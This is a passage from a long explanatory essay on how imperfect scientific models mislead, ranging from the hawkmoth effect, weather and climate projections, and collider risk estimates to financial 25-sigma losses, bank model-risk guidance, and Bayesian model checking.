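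Mayo-Wilson (2015), in *Structural Chaos*, found a similar tension. He calls a set of models structurally chaotic if, from any starting state, models as close as we like to a given one can lead to any part of the range. He proved that a set is structurally chaotic whenever the given model is chaotic and the set includes every model that the data can't distinguish from it. Yet many of these models are structurally stable by the usual definitions. His result only partly supports Frigg and colleagues' worry, because it shows that some nearby models give badly wrong forecasts, but not that most do. He also counts some very odd models as nearby, such as one in which the fish obey a different law at exactly one density.

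### Whether the pond is typical

Frigg and colleagues measured how close the two pond laws are by the most their results can differ after one step. Nabergall and colleagues proved two theorems to show that this test is too easy to pass. By the first theorem, if we mix a small enough amount of any bounded rule into any other, however different, each step changes by as little as we like. For example, adding a fine ripple to the logistic curve could change the next density by less than 0.005 everywhere and still reverse the curve's slope in many places.

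The second theorem shows that formulas with large coefficients can have tiny values between 0 and 1. A formula that is tiny in that range can also be huge outside it. For instance, x¹⁰⁰ − x¹⁰¹ is never more than 0.0037 between 0 and 1, but at x = 2 it is about −10³⁰. Nabergall and colleagues argue that the correction in the pond example is also large, though it seems small. It has a fairly large coefficient, and it looks enormous when plotted from −2 to 3.

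The theorems are correct, but they don't discredit this example. A density can't be below 0 or above 1, so the size of the correction outside that range doesn't matter. The correction has no hidden ripple within the range, because the slopes of the two curves never differ by more than 0.08, while the slope of the logistic curve reaches 4. Because the logistic map doubles small differences, most other smooth corrections of this size would probably have ruined the forecast about as quickly.

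Nabergall and colleagues have a better point when they ask whether real models behave like the pond. They say climate scientists and meteorologists usually find that small changes to a model, such as retuning a parameter, don't alter its forecasts much. Sometimes a change matters a great deal. Viscosity has little effect on most of the air around a wing, but without it the wing couldn't set up the circulation that keeps an aeroplane in the air. A model that left out the chemical reactions on polar clouds couldn't have produced the ozone hole from any starting point. Scientists could identify and add these missing processes. Nabergall and colleagues conclude that modellers have to find out case by case which errors matter, and can't rely on a general theorem to do so.

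Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that these criticisms fail. They restate their position as the claim that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, then structural error places limits in principle on the probabilities it can provide. This is more guarded than the claim about the slightest error in any nonlinear model. A limit in principle may also be too distant to matter, as when predicting the next few swings of a pendulum.

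Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, takes a middle position. He observes that both sides accept structural error as a real worry in some cases, and disagree mainly about how widely it applies and how it relates to structural stability. He agrees with Frigg and colleagues that a difference in the pattern of trajectories can sometimes make a model's predictions unreliable. But he thinks demanding proof of structural stability is hopeless, since it might disqualify most climate models. He would instead ask whether a particular prediction is stable enough for its intended use.

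Much of this dispute is about whether structural error resembles chaos. *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos* (2022) argues that the resemblance matters less than both sides suppose, because chaos-like behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for small flaws in a model to produce wrong results. For example, a simple pendulum isn't chaotic, but the timing error in the small-angle formula still grows with each swing.

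### The record of weather forecasting

Weather forecasters use imperfect models of a chaotic system, and they find out within days whether they were right. A post on the butterfly effect at RealClimate (2005), a blog by climate scientists, was nearly as pessimistic as Frigg and colleagues about tracking the weather. It said that errors in all weather models will make them diverge from the real weather within a few days, however good the starting point.

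Nabergall and colleagues accept that forecasts go wrong mainly because of errors in the models, rather than errors in the starting measurements. One of their examples is Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York and New Jersey in October 2012. Seven to ten days ahead, the ensemble from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted that the storm would strike the New York area, while the American weather service's ensemble predicted that it would head out to sea. Both ensembles covered a range of starting conditions, but someone who looked only at the American one would have concluded that New York was probably safe. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model error, because the two centres also estimate the current state of the atmosphere differently.

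The European model was also imperfect, yet it was right a week or more in advance, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the slightest structural error spoils a forecast for decision-makers. One successful forecast could be luck, but weather services have gained roughly a day of useful range per decade since about 1980, and Nabergall and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in forecasts to better models.

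If better equations have improved the forecasts, errors in the equations must have made earlier forecasts worse, as Frigg and colleagues say. But the improvement also means that models closer to the truth have given better forecasts, as the closeness-to-goodness link predicts. The same is true of the pond. If the correction in the true law were ten times smaller, 0.002y(1 − y), the model's figure for week 8 would be too low by 0.06 instead of 0.53. Since errors double each week on average, a tenfold improvement in the model extends its useful range by about three weeks.

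Frigg and colleagues define the link as holding for all later times, which makes it false for the pond, because even the smaller error would eventually ruin the forecast. The link can still hold for a limited time, so a forecasting model's domain of validity has to include how far ahead it can predict. We can work out that limit for the pond because we know the true law, but a weather service has to learn it by comparing thousands of past forecasts with what happened.

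Forecasts of long-run averages may remain accurate after forecasts for particular dates have failed. RealClimate points out that chaos doesn't necessarily prevent scientists from predicting the climate, meaning the statistics of the weather. Under the logistic map, the pond is less than a tenth full in about 20% of weeks for almost any starting density. When Frigg and colleagues ran their ensembles for 16 and 32 weeks, the distributions under the two laws began to look alike again. But they warn that two similar laws may not have similar long-run statistics, and that a changing system like the Earth's climate has no fixed long-run distribution.

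## Probabilities that assume the model is right

The casino in the fish-pond example did its arithmetic correctly, but it went broke because it took bets on a pond using odds from a model of the pond. If 1% of the model's runs end in some range, the pond has a 1% chance of ending there, provided the model is right. Every probability calculated from a model depends on this condition, though people usually leave it out when they report the number. Leaving it out matters little for a 30% chance of rain but much more for a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, because the model is far more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen.

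Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to put the condition back. Let X be a catastrophe, and let A be the claim that the argument behind the risk estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. A safety report provides only P(X|A). Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and thinks that even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. The first term is then just under one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

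The second term would have been too small to matter if the report had put the risk at 10%, but it would have kept the total at one in a million even if the report had called the catastrophe impossible. Doubt about an argument could in principle lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but when the estimate is already close to zero, almost any error will be an underestimate.

The chance of a flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones. The flaw can be in the theory, in the model built from it or in the calculation. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the physics, but their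 model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy.

### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to fears that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. One fear concerned strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary nuclei into more of themselves. Physicists answered it for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State by pointing out that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all over the galaxy. Any dangerous strangelets these collisions produced would end up inside newly forming stars and destroy them. The physicists used the number of exploding stars that astronomers see to calculate a risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

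That argument has about 30 steps. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the case for its safety. Physicists had counted the Earth's survival as evidence, but people can only live on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

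For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, the worry was black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered it in 2008 with three arguments, each covering the case in which the earlier ones fail:

- Several physical theories imply that such tiny black holes would evaporate at once.
- If they didn't, cosmic rays would be making them too. Only black holes that quickly lost their electric charge could be harmless when cosmic rays make them and dangerous when a collider does, and physicists don't expect them to lose it.
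- If that is also wrong, either the black holes would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last anyway, or they would already have consumed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

If each of the three arguments had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. If they share an assumption, that figure is too low.

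Ord and colleagues admired this structure but didn't think it settled the question. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, then with 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the chance of destroying the Earth would have to be below 1.5 in ten million. If the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be overconfident to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument.

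The obvious objection is that P(not A) and P(X|not A) are guesses. Ord and colleagues acknowledge this and add that we have very little idea of the second. For very small risks, these guesses determine nearly the whole answer. In the first example, changing P(X|not A) from 1 in 1,000 to one in a million lowers the total from one in a million to two in a billion, which is almost the report's figure. To choose between the two values, a reader has to ask how likely the catastrophe would seem if the report had never been written. Many flaws in a safety argument would leave the danger as far-fetched as it was before the argument was made. Tegmark and Bostrom's correction is an example, since the repaired argument gave a lower risk than the earlier estimate.

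Other critics worried that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal. Their reply seems right, but it relies on a judgement about physical mechanisms, and setting P(X|not A) for a collider requires the same kind of judgement. They also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% chance that the risk is one in a million brings the total to about one in ten million.

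So the formula gives a good reason to distrust very small probabilities, but it can't by itself determine what should replace them. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. That is less than the chance of guessing a random 40-digit number on the first try. Even if such a figure is the correct output of a calculation, nobody can be that sure of the calculation.

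### Model-land

Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, describe an imaginary world in which simulations are perfect. If an event happens in 30% of a model's runs in model-land, it has a 30% chance of happening. Researchers find model-land comfortable because their statistical methods are valid there and they can prove theorems. People slip into it easily because they tend to use the same name for a simulated variable and its real counterpart. An economist, for example, may write "household consumption" for both.

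Thompson and Smith are most concerned about what they call Big Surprises, which happen when something that a model can't simulate turns out to matter. The fish-pond model has no variable for pollution, for example, so no number of runs will show a chemical spill killing the fish. Such an event invalidates the forecast, and forecasting the pond then requires a different model, whereas a forecaster who gave rain a 30% chance can keep using her model after it rains. In Ord and colleagues' formula, Big Surprises belong in the second term, and anyone who reports a model's probabilities without adjusting them treats that term as zero.

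How to get out of model-land depends on the task. In weather-like tasks, forecasters can compare many predictions with what happened. They can then state, with each forecast, how reliable forecasts for that season and that many days ahead have been. The Start Network, a group of humanitarian charities, has 72 hours after an alert to decide whether to release money and where to send it. For a heatwave in Pakistan in 2018, Thompson and Smith found that forecasts were reliable several days ahead, which left enough time to help vulnerable people. They expect forecasts for some other hazards to contain almost no information. In those cases, the charities should decide on other grounds, even if the forecasts are the best available.

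In climate-like tasks, the outcome comes too late to help with the decision. Thompson and Smith recommend using expert judgement, informed by how well the model reproduces the past, to estimate how far the real outcome may be from the model's. They don't think running many different models solves the problem, because there are infinitely many ways to write a model and nobody has shown that the few dozen that exist are a fair sample. This is a particular concern where the hawkmoth effect occurs.

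Kennedy and O'Hagan's method assumes that the model is imperfect, so the claim that all statistical methods for climate-like models assume a perfect model, even those that estimate the size of the discrepancy, goes too far. But O'Hagan's machine showed that a discrepancy term corrects a parameter only if someone already knows the shape of the error, so his method also depends on expert judgement, which can be wrong. Physicists, for example, have often understated the errors in their measurements of physical constants. In a climate-like task, nobody can check the experts' record on the same question.

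### A 90% range with a two-thirds chance

Thompson and Smith's main example of expert judgement comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The *Summary for Policymakers* of its fifth report gives an average warming of 3.7°C between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100 for the highest of four emissions scenarios, with a range of 2.6 to 4.8°C. The range covers the middle 90% of the spread between climate models, so in model-land the real warming would have a 10% chance of falling outside it.

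The IPCC instead called the range "likely", which it defines as a probability of 66 to 100%. This allowed up to a 34% chance that the warming would fall outside the range, even if emissions followed the scenario exactly. Thompson and Smith read this as roughly a two-thirds chance that the warming would fall within it. If the chance is exactly two-thirds and the uncertainty follows a bell curve, a true 90% range would run from about 1.8 to 5.6°C. They point out that scientists who had worked on the models helped make the IPCC's adjustment, and that it had more effect than the thousands of hours spent refining the original range.

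*Long-term Climate Change*, a chapter of the same report, explains the adjustment. Scientists can use several kinds of evidence to estimate the transient climate response, which is the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. The IPCC's "likely" range for this quantity coincided with the middle 90% of the models, so the IPCC also gave the label "likely" to the models' 90% range for future warming. Its judgement about how much to trust the models rested partly on evidence from outside them.

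The sea-level projections in the *Summary for Policymakers* contain something close to a Big Surprise. For the highest scenario, the likely rise by 2081–2100 is 0.45 to 0.82 metres. The IPCC told readers that this range leaves out a possible collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet that rest on the sea floor. A footnote warns that if the collapse began, the sea could rise well above the range. The IPCC couldn't give the collapse a precise probability, but it had medium confidence that it would add no more than several tenths of a metre this century.

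### Models that ran too hot

Before its sixth report, published in 2021, the IPCC had mostly given every climate model equal weight and used the average and spread of the results. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022) explains that this "model democracy" worked reasonably well largely because the models' range happened to agree with other evidence. It stopped working with the generation of models that scientists prepared for the sixth report.

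The problem was equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 27% of the new models it was higher than in any model of the previous generation, and in 18% it was above 5°C. But evidence from recent warming, the distant past and the physics of clouds and other processes had narrowed the IPCC's likely range to 2.5–4°C. Many of the high-sensitivity models also reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those tested on the last ice age had trouble reproducing it too. The 18% figure depends on which models research groups happened to build, and many of those groups share ideas and computer code, so it isn't the probability that the Earth's sensitivity is above 5°C.

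For the sixth report, the IPCC averaged the results of three studies that had weighted the models by how well they matched observed warming. It combined this average with results from an emulator, a much simpler and faster model that scientists had tuned to the new estimate of sensitivity. Depending on the scenario, the resulting projections for 2100 were 0.2 to 0.7°C lower than the plain average of the models. The IPCC had therefore changed the range itself, whereas in the fifth report it had kept the models' range and lowered its confidence in it.

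The IPCC supplied these corrected projections only for global temperature and sea level. Someone studying rainfall in Spain still had to use the models directly, and many researchers kept averaging all of them. In the *Nature* comment *Climate simulations* (2022), Zeke Hausfather and colleagues urged other researchers to weigh the models as the IPCC had. In Carbon Brief, they suggested two simple methods.

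One option is to use only models whose transient climate response is between 1.4 and 2.2°C. This gives nearly the same global warming as the IPCC's method and discards about 40% of the models. But a model that is too sensitive may still simulate other things well. For instance, future drought in the American southwest is very uncertain, but that uncertainty depends little on the models' sensitivity.

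The other method keeps every model and uses each one's results for a world that has warmed by, say, 2°C, whenever that happens. Researchers then need another way to estimate when that warming will occur. The method is less reliable for effects that depend on how fast the world warmed. Hausfather and colleagues would also keep the hot models for studying unlikely but very damaging outcomes, since a sensitivity above 5°C remains possible.

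Climate-impact researchers took up the problem the same year. Lange (2022), in *Too Hot To Be True*, told a workshop of impact modellers that harmful effects appear earlier and are larger by 2100 with the new models than with the old ones. *Hot models and assessed warming*, a seminar by Schmidt and Hausfather for climate scientists, also presented the effective use of these models as a challenge for the field.

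### Twenty-five standard deviations

Climate scientists noticed that their models disagreed with other evidence decades before the outcome they were forecasting, whereas bankers often discovered problems with their models by losing money. In August 2007, a large hedge fund run by Goldman Sachs was down 27% since the start of the year. The bank's chief financial officer, David Viniar, blamed "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how long an investor should expect to wait for one such loss if daily results follow a normal distribution (the bell curve).

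| Loss, in standard deviations | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 2 | 44 trading days |
| 3 | 3 years |
| 4 | 126 years |
| 5 | 14,000 years |
| 8 | 6.4 × 10¹² years |
| 25 | 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years |

The waits grow so quickly because the chance of a loss of k standard deviations shrinks roughly as e^(−k²/2). The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old, so even a loss of eight standard deviations should almost certainly never have happened. Some commentators at the time said losses like Goldman's should happen once in 100,000 years. Under a normal distribution, a loss of only about 5.4 standard deviations is that rare.

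Dowd and colleagues say it is always possible that Goldman was unlucky, though this is hard to believe. Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives an argument that makes the calculation more exact. After the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, at least two of its partners blamed a "10 sigma" event, a move of ten standard deviations. Taleb asks whether the move was really that rare or whether they had measured it with the wrong distribution. Under a normal distribution, the chance of such a move is about 1 in 10²³. Under one fat-tailed distribution of the same scale, in which extreme events are much more common, it is 1 in 203. Suppose an investor initially gave the fat-tailed distribution only a one in ten billion chance of being right. By Bayes's rule, a single 10-sigma move should shift her odds to 65 billion to one in its favour. The move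 the partners blamed was therefore very strong evidence that they had been using the wrong distribution.

Under the same fat-tailed distribution, a 25-sigma move has a chance of about 1 in 1,250, or roughly once in five years of trading. Dowd and colleagues argue that fat tails do not excuse the banks, because moving the decimal point a hundred places makes no practical difference to a probability as small as the one the normal distribution gives. They underestimate how much the choice of distribution can matter, and the size of the difference strengthens their case against the normal distribution.

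Fat tails alone don't explain several such days in a row. If the days were independent, the chance of three in a row would be one in two billion even under Taleb's distribution. Markets tend to have calm periods and turbulent ones, and a standard deviation measured in a calm period is too small for a turbulent one. If the true standard deviation had risen tenfold, Viniar's 25-sigma moves would have been 2.5-sigma moves, which a normal distribution produces about once in 160 days. We can tell from the losses that something in the model was badly wrong, but not which part.

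A bank can compare its forecasts of daily losses with what happens, as weather forecasters do with theirs. It can soon check whether losses predicted to occur once a month do occur that often. But a year has only about 250 trading days, so the bank may need decades of data to check losses predicted to occur once in ten years, and the test is weakest for the losses that could ruin it.

### Model risk in American banks

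In April 2011, two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7. It defined model risk as the potential harm from decisions based on model results that are wrong or misused. A model may contain errors, or a bank may apply a sound model to a product or market it wasn't designed for. A bank can do the latter without deciding to, when the market changes and the model stays the same.

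The supervisors' main remedy was "effective challenge", meaning criticism by informed people who are independent enough to be objective and have the authority to get the model changed. They warned against relying on the model's users for this, because users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. They also wanted banks to test models with extreme inputs, limit what each model could be used for, and look for shared assumptions that could make several models fail together. They accepted that checking could not eliminate model risk, and suggested deliberately cautious estimates as further protection.

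On 17 April 2026 the two supervisors and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter document, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge and still advises banks to compare a model's results with real outcomes. But it lets a bank with an urgent need use a model before it has been validated, as long as the bank gives more attention to the model's limitations. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says that the new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and that supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

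The new definition of a model also excludes the kind of simple arithmetic done in spreadsheets. That may save banks a lot of paperwork, but Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real use.

The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the supervisors considered too new and fast-changing. On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a separate framework, *Super Intelligence* (2026), to help its examiners assess how banks use these systems. The OCC suggests basing controls on the harm a failure could do, so a simple program that can move money might need stricter controls than a sophisticated one that only helps draft internal documents. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework doesn't create new supervisory expectations for banks.

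## How scientists test a model they already know to be inexact

With enough data, a statistician can show that almost any model is false. Suppose a coin lands heads 50.5% of the time and she models it as fair. In 100 tosses, the expected surplus of heads is a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to notice. In a million tosses of the same coin, it is ten standard deviations, and a significance test will reject the model. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) repeats a saying among statisticians that the chi-squared statistic, a standard measure of misfit, is ultimately a measure of sample size. If every model is false, scientists learn nothing by testing only whether a model is true.

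The rejected model is still good enough for deciding which football team kicks off, but not for a casino that takes even-money bets on the coin, because customers who always choose heads will win 1% of what they stake, on average. The philosopher Wendy Parker argues that scientists should test a climate model for what she calls adequacy for purpose, meaning whether it is good enough for a stated use, such as predicting global warming to within a given margin. She also argues that success in one use may be little evidence of adequacy for another.

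A model's adequacy is hard to measure. Wenmackers and Vanpoucke (2012), in *Models and Simulations in Material Science*, describe a good model as one that balances being useful against being too wrong. They note that scientists can compare how well several models match a set of data but can't measure the distance from a model to reality, and that different measures of fit can rank the same models differently. Gelman and Shalizi advise starting from the inference someone wants to draw, working out which errors would invalidate it, and designing a test that would detect those errors.

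### Estimation and criticism

George Box thought statisticians needed two kinds of inference but kept trying to use only one. They need estimation to work out a model's parameters on the assumption that the model is right, and criticism to check whether the data could plausibly have come from that model. Box (1982), in *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, describes research as an alternation between the two. When criticism reveals a misfit, the scientist uses it to find a better model, estimates that model's parameters and criticises it in turn, often with a new experiment. Because early results usually change the questions, he advised spending no more than a quarter of the time and money on the first experiment.

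In one of his examples, an experimenter is about to run ten trials. She expects about 20% to succeed, and she holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen 4 successes in 20 trials. She can calculate in advance how probable each result is. Three or more successes have a 33% chance, and eight or more have a 0.13% chance.

Suppose she gets eight. Bayes's rule combines her 4 successes in 20 with the new 8 in 10 and gives an estimate of 40%, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. That is far from both the 20% she expected and the 80% she saw, but the calculation doesn't include a check on her assumptions. The 0.13% probability gives her a reason to doubt them, since either something very unlikely has happened or they were wrong.

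Criticism matters even more if she is certain of the 20%, perhaps because the five-sided top she is spinning looks perfectly balanced. Her estimate will then stay at 20% however the top lands. But a balanced top would land on a given side eight or more times in ten spins only about once in 13,000 sets of ten, so that result should make her doubt that the top is balanced.

### Posterior predictive checks

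The experimenter made her predictions before she saw any data. Most Bayesian statisticians now check a model after fitting it, and Covington and Miller (2025), in *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks*, name the posterior predictive check as the most common method. It works like this:

1. Fit the model, which gives a probability to each setting of its parameters.
2. Draw a setting at random according to those probabilities, and use it to simulate a data set as large as the real one.
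3. Repeat the second step many times.
4. Choose a feature of the data, such as the lowest value, and count how often the simulated data sets are at least as extreme in that feature as the real one.

The fraction in the last step is the posterior predictive p-value. If it is very low, the fitted model hardly ever produces data like the real data in that respect.

The textbook example comes from the American astronomer Simon Newcomb, who timed light over 7,442 metres in 1882. Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk discuss the case in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (2005). Newcomb made 66 measurements, usually written as nanoseconds above or below 24,800. Two of them are −44 and −2, and the other 64 lie between 16 and 40. A normal distribution fitted to all 66 has a mean of 26.2 and a standard deviation of 10.7. In simulated sets of 66 measurements from this distribution, the lowest value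 is typically around 1, and fewer than one set in a million contains anything as low as −44.

The textbook also compares the sixth-lowest and sixth-highest measurements to check whether the middle of the data is lopsided. About 21% of simulated data sets were at least as lopsided as Newcomb's, so the textbook finds no problem there. The normal model fails badly for extreme values but seems acceptable for the middle of the data. A statistician could replace it with a distribution that allows occasional extreme readings.

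But neither check found the error that mattered most for Newcomb's purpose, which was to measure the speed of light. On his scale the modern value is 33, while the normal model gives a 95% interval of about 23.6 to 28.8 for the average. Throwing out the two low readings moves the estimate only to 27.75 and narrows the interval to between 26.5 and 29.0. Something in the apparatus or the procedure must have made the readings as a whole about five nanoseconds too low. Comparing the readings with a model fitted to them can't reveal a constant error, because it shifts both by the same amount, so other measurements of the speed of light were needed to find it.

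The p-values are also a problem because, as Hjort and colleagues point out, the method uses the data twice, first to fit the model and then to test it. Fitting has therefore already moved the model towards the data before the test. If the chosen feature were the average, the simulated averages would cluster round the real one and the model would pass whatever the average was. More generally, these p-values tend to bunch around 50%, so 21% may be more surprising than it looks. Hjort and colleagues recommend simulating many data sets from the model and the starting beliefs, running the complete check on each, and seeing how often the p-value comes out as low as the real one. This takes much more computing, and the result depends heavily on the starting beliefs.

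Gelman (2014) doesn't accept that uncalibrated p-values are a problem. In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, an exchange with the epidemiologist posted on Gelman's blog, he says the p-value is just the probability that replicated data would be more extreme than the real data. He prefers to do the checks with graphs anyway. He asks whether the aim is to reject models at a fixed rate or to explore how a model misfits. He seems to be right when the aim is to explore, since an uncalibrated p-value then does little harm. But a report that a model passed a check is worth little unless a bad model would probably have failed it.

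Covington and Miller raise the further difficulty that an analyst has to choose among infinitely many features to check, and needs some idea of what is wrong before she can choose well. Their method converts all the random quantities in the model into numbers that should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the model is right, so the same few standard tests work for any model. The method doesn't always show where the fault is. For instance, if the noise in the data is much more extreme than the model allows, the estimated spread of the noise will look wrong too, and the analyst has to decide separately which assumption to give up.

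### Whether checking is part of Bayesian reasoning

Bayesian updating divides belief only among the models on a list, so it can make one of them look certain even when an unlisted model is far more probable. Box illustrated this with invented figures. Suppose a scientist is considering three models, and after she collects data their probabilities are 0.1%, 0.1% and 99.8%. There may be a fourth model, which she hasn't thought of, that is a thousand times more probable than the other three together. If she had listed it, the third model's probability would have been about 0.1%.

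Gelman and Shalizi argue that model checking lies outside Bayesian updating. Updating can't show that all the models under consideration are bad, because their probabilities always add up to 100%. Adding "none of the above" as an option doesn't help, since nobody can calculate how probable the data are under a model that nobody has written down. In a predictive check, the statistician deduces what sort of data the model would produce, compares that with the real data, and can reject the model without having another to replace it.

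One example comes from Gelman's work with Gary King on American state legislatures. Gelman and King studied what happens when a state redraws its electoral districts. They began with the usual model, in which redrawing shifts the advantage towards one party by a fixed amount. On a graph of each state's partisan bias before and after, this model gives two parallel lines, one for states that redrew their districts and one for states that didn't. When they plotted the data, the lines weren't parallel. Bias carried over from one election to the next much more strongly where the districts had stayed the same. The main effect of redrawing was therefore to reduce bias, whichever party the bias had favoured. Updating the first model's parameter estimates could not have revealed this effect, because the model had no parameter for it.

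A psychology journal published the paper in 2013 along with several replies. Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that scientists need to check their models but thinks the p-value is a poor way to do it. He generated 50 data points from a curve, with some outliers, and fitted a straight line. The upward bend was easy to see on a graph, but when he measured it using the two end points and the two middle points, the p-value was 0.116, too high to reject the line. He then added a squared term to the model and allowed for outliers. He estimated the squared term at 0.23, with a 95% interval of 0.20 to 0.26, well above the zero that a straight line would imply.

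Kruschke also showed that a test can make the opposite error and reject a correct model. He invented an odd feature, a kind of twist in the outliers, and got a p-value of 0.032 against the model that had generated the data. An analyst who wants a model to fail can keep trying features until it fails on one. He advises skipping the p-value, writing a larger model that includes the suspected pattern, and estimating the new parameter by Bayes's rule.

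This is good advice once someone has noticed a pattern, and Gelman and Shalizi also recommend graphs and larger models. But Kruschke noticed the bend by looking. He suggests that this step may be Bayesian too, because some psychologists model perception as inference from a stock of patterns the mind already expects. Even if they are right, no analyst can write those patterns down and calculate with them, so the larger model still came from outside the original calculation. In *The humble Bayesian*, Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013) also accept much of the criticism of standard Bayesian practice but defend a fully Bayesian view of model checking. All of them think the step is necessary, and they disagree largely about what to call it.

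### Data the model has not seen

An out-of-sample test avoids using the data twice by comparing a model's predictions with data that nobody used to build or fit it. A successful prediction is stronger evidence for a model if a bad model would probably have got it wrong. Suppose a good model has a 90% chance of matching some new data and a bad one has a 10% chance. A match then multiplies the odds that the model is good by nine. If the modellers had adjusted the parameters until the model matched those data, the chances might be 99% and 95%, and the match would multiply the odds by only about 1.04. Climate modellers, for example, adjust uncertain numbers in their descriptions of clouds until the simulated Earth gains and loses heat at about the right rates. Matching those rates is therefore almost no evidence that their models are good.

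Scientists can test a model on existing data, as long as those data had no influence on the model. A statistician can fit the model to half the data and test it on the other half. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) tried this on Newcomb's measurements, and the normal model failed on the standard deviation. An ordinary check can hardly fail on that, because the fit sets the model's standard deviation to match the data. With a split, the −44 is in only one half, so the spread of one half poorly predicts the spread of the other. But Covington and Miller note that splitting wastes information, since each fit uses only part of the data, and that analysts usually have to repeat the fit for several splits. And if an analyst tries twenty versions of a model on the second half and keeps the best, that half has influenced the model and no longer provides an independent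 test.

Testing a model on data held back at random checks it only under the conditions in which the data were collected. O'Hagan's straight line for a machine with friction would pass such a test on data from efforts between 0 and 4, where it is never far from the real curve. At an effort of 6, however, the line predicts 3.4 units of work and the machine does 3.0, so someone who plans to run the machine at 6 needs readings taken near that effort.

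Vanpoucke's work on tiny wires shows how fitting and testing a model can get mixed up. When physicists put a little platinum on a germanium surface and heat it, wires one atom wide appear. A scanning tunnelling microscope can show the wires' shape but not which element they contain, and the experimenters called them platinum nanowires. Vanpoucke and a colleague proposed several arrangements of atoms, calculated what each would look like under the microscope, kept the features that best matched the real images, and repeated this a few times. In the final arrangement, the wires are germanium and the platinum lies beneath them. It reproduced all the relevant features of the images, which is some evidence for it, since earlier arrangements had not. But the two researchers had revised the arrangement to match those images, so a measurement that could tell the two elements apart would be a much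 stronger test. Wenmackers and Vanpoucke ask how far to trust the result, given that nobody can put an error bar on it.

### Why nobody can verify a model of an open system

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued in *Science* in 1994 that scientists can't verify, or prove true, a numerical model of a natural system. They were objecting to official claims to have verified or validated such models, including models of groundwater around proposed nuclear waste sites. A mathematician can prove that a program solves its equations correctly, because everything relevant is in the equations. But natural systems are open, in the sense that scientists never know all the inputs, apply measurements of small rock samples to whole hillsides, and need further assumptions to interpret those measurements. A wrong model can also give the right output because two of its errors cancel.

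In a basic groundwater model, for example, the height of the water table depends on the ratio of how much rain soaks in to how easily the rock lets water through. Doubling both leaves every water level unchanged but makes the water flow twice as fast. A model tuned to the levels in a hundred wells could therefore match them all and still predict that contamination will reach a village in forty years when it will take twenty.

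Oreskes and her colleagues concluded that observations can confirm a model only partly. Each observation that matches the model gives it some support, and many varied matches give it more, but they never rule out a different model that fits equally well. They thought models were most useful for exploring what-if questions and for challenging what scientists already believe.

Their argument applies to more than models, since no laboratory is perfectly closed either, and by their standard no empirical claim is ever verified. A weather service can still learn how reliable its forecasts are by checking thousands of them. The argument is stronger for a waste site that has to stay safe for ten thousand years, because nobody can collect a similar record for it.

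### Robustness analysis

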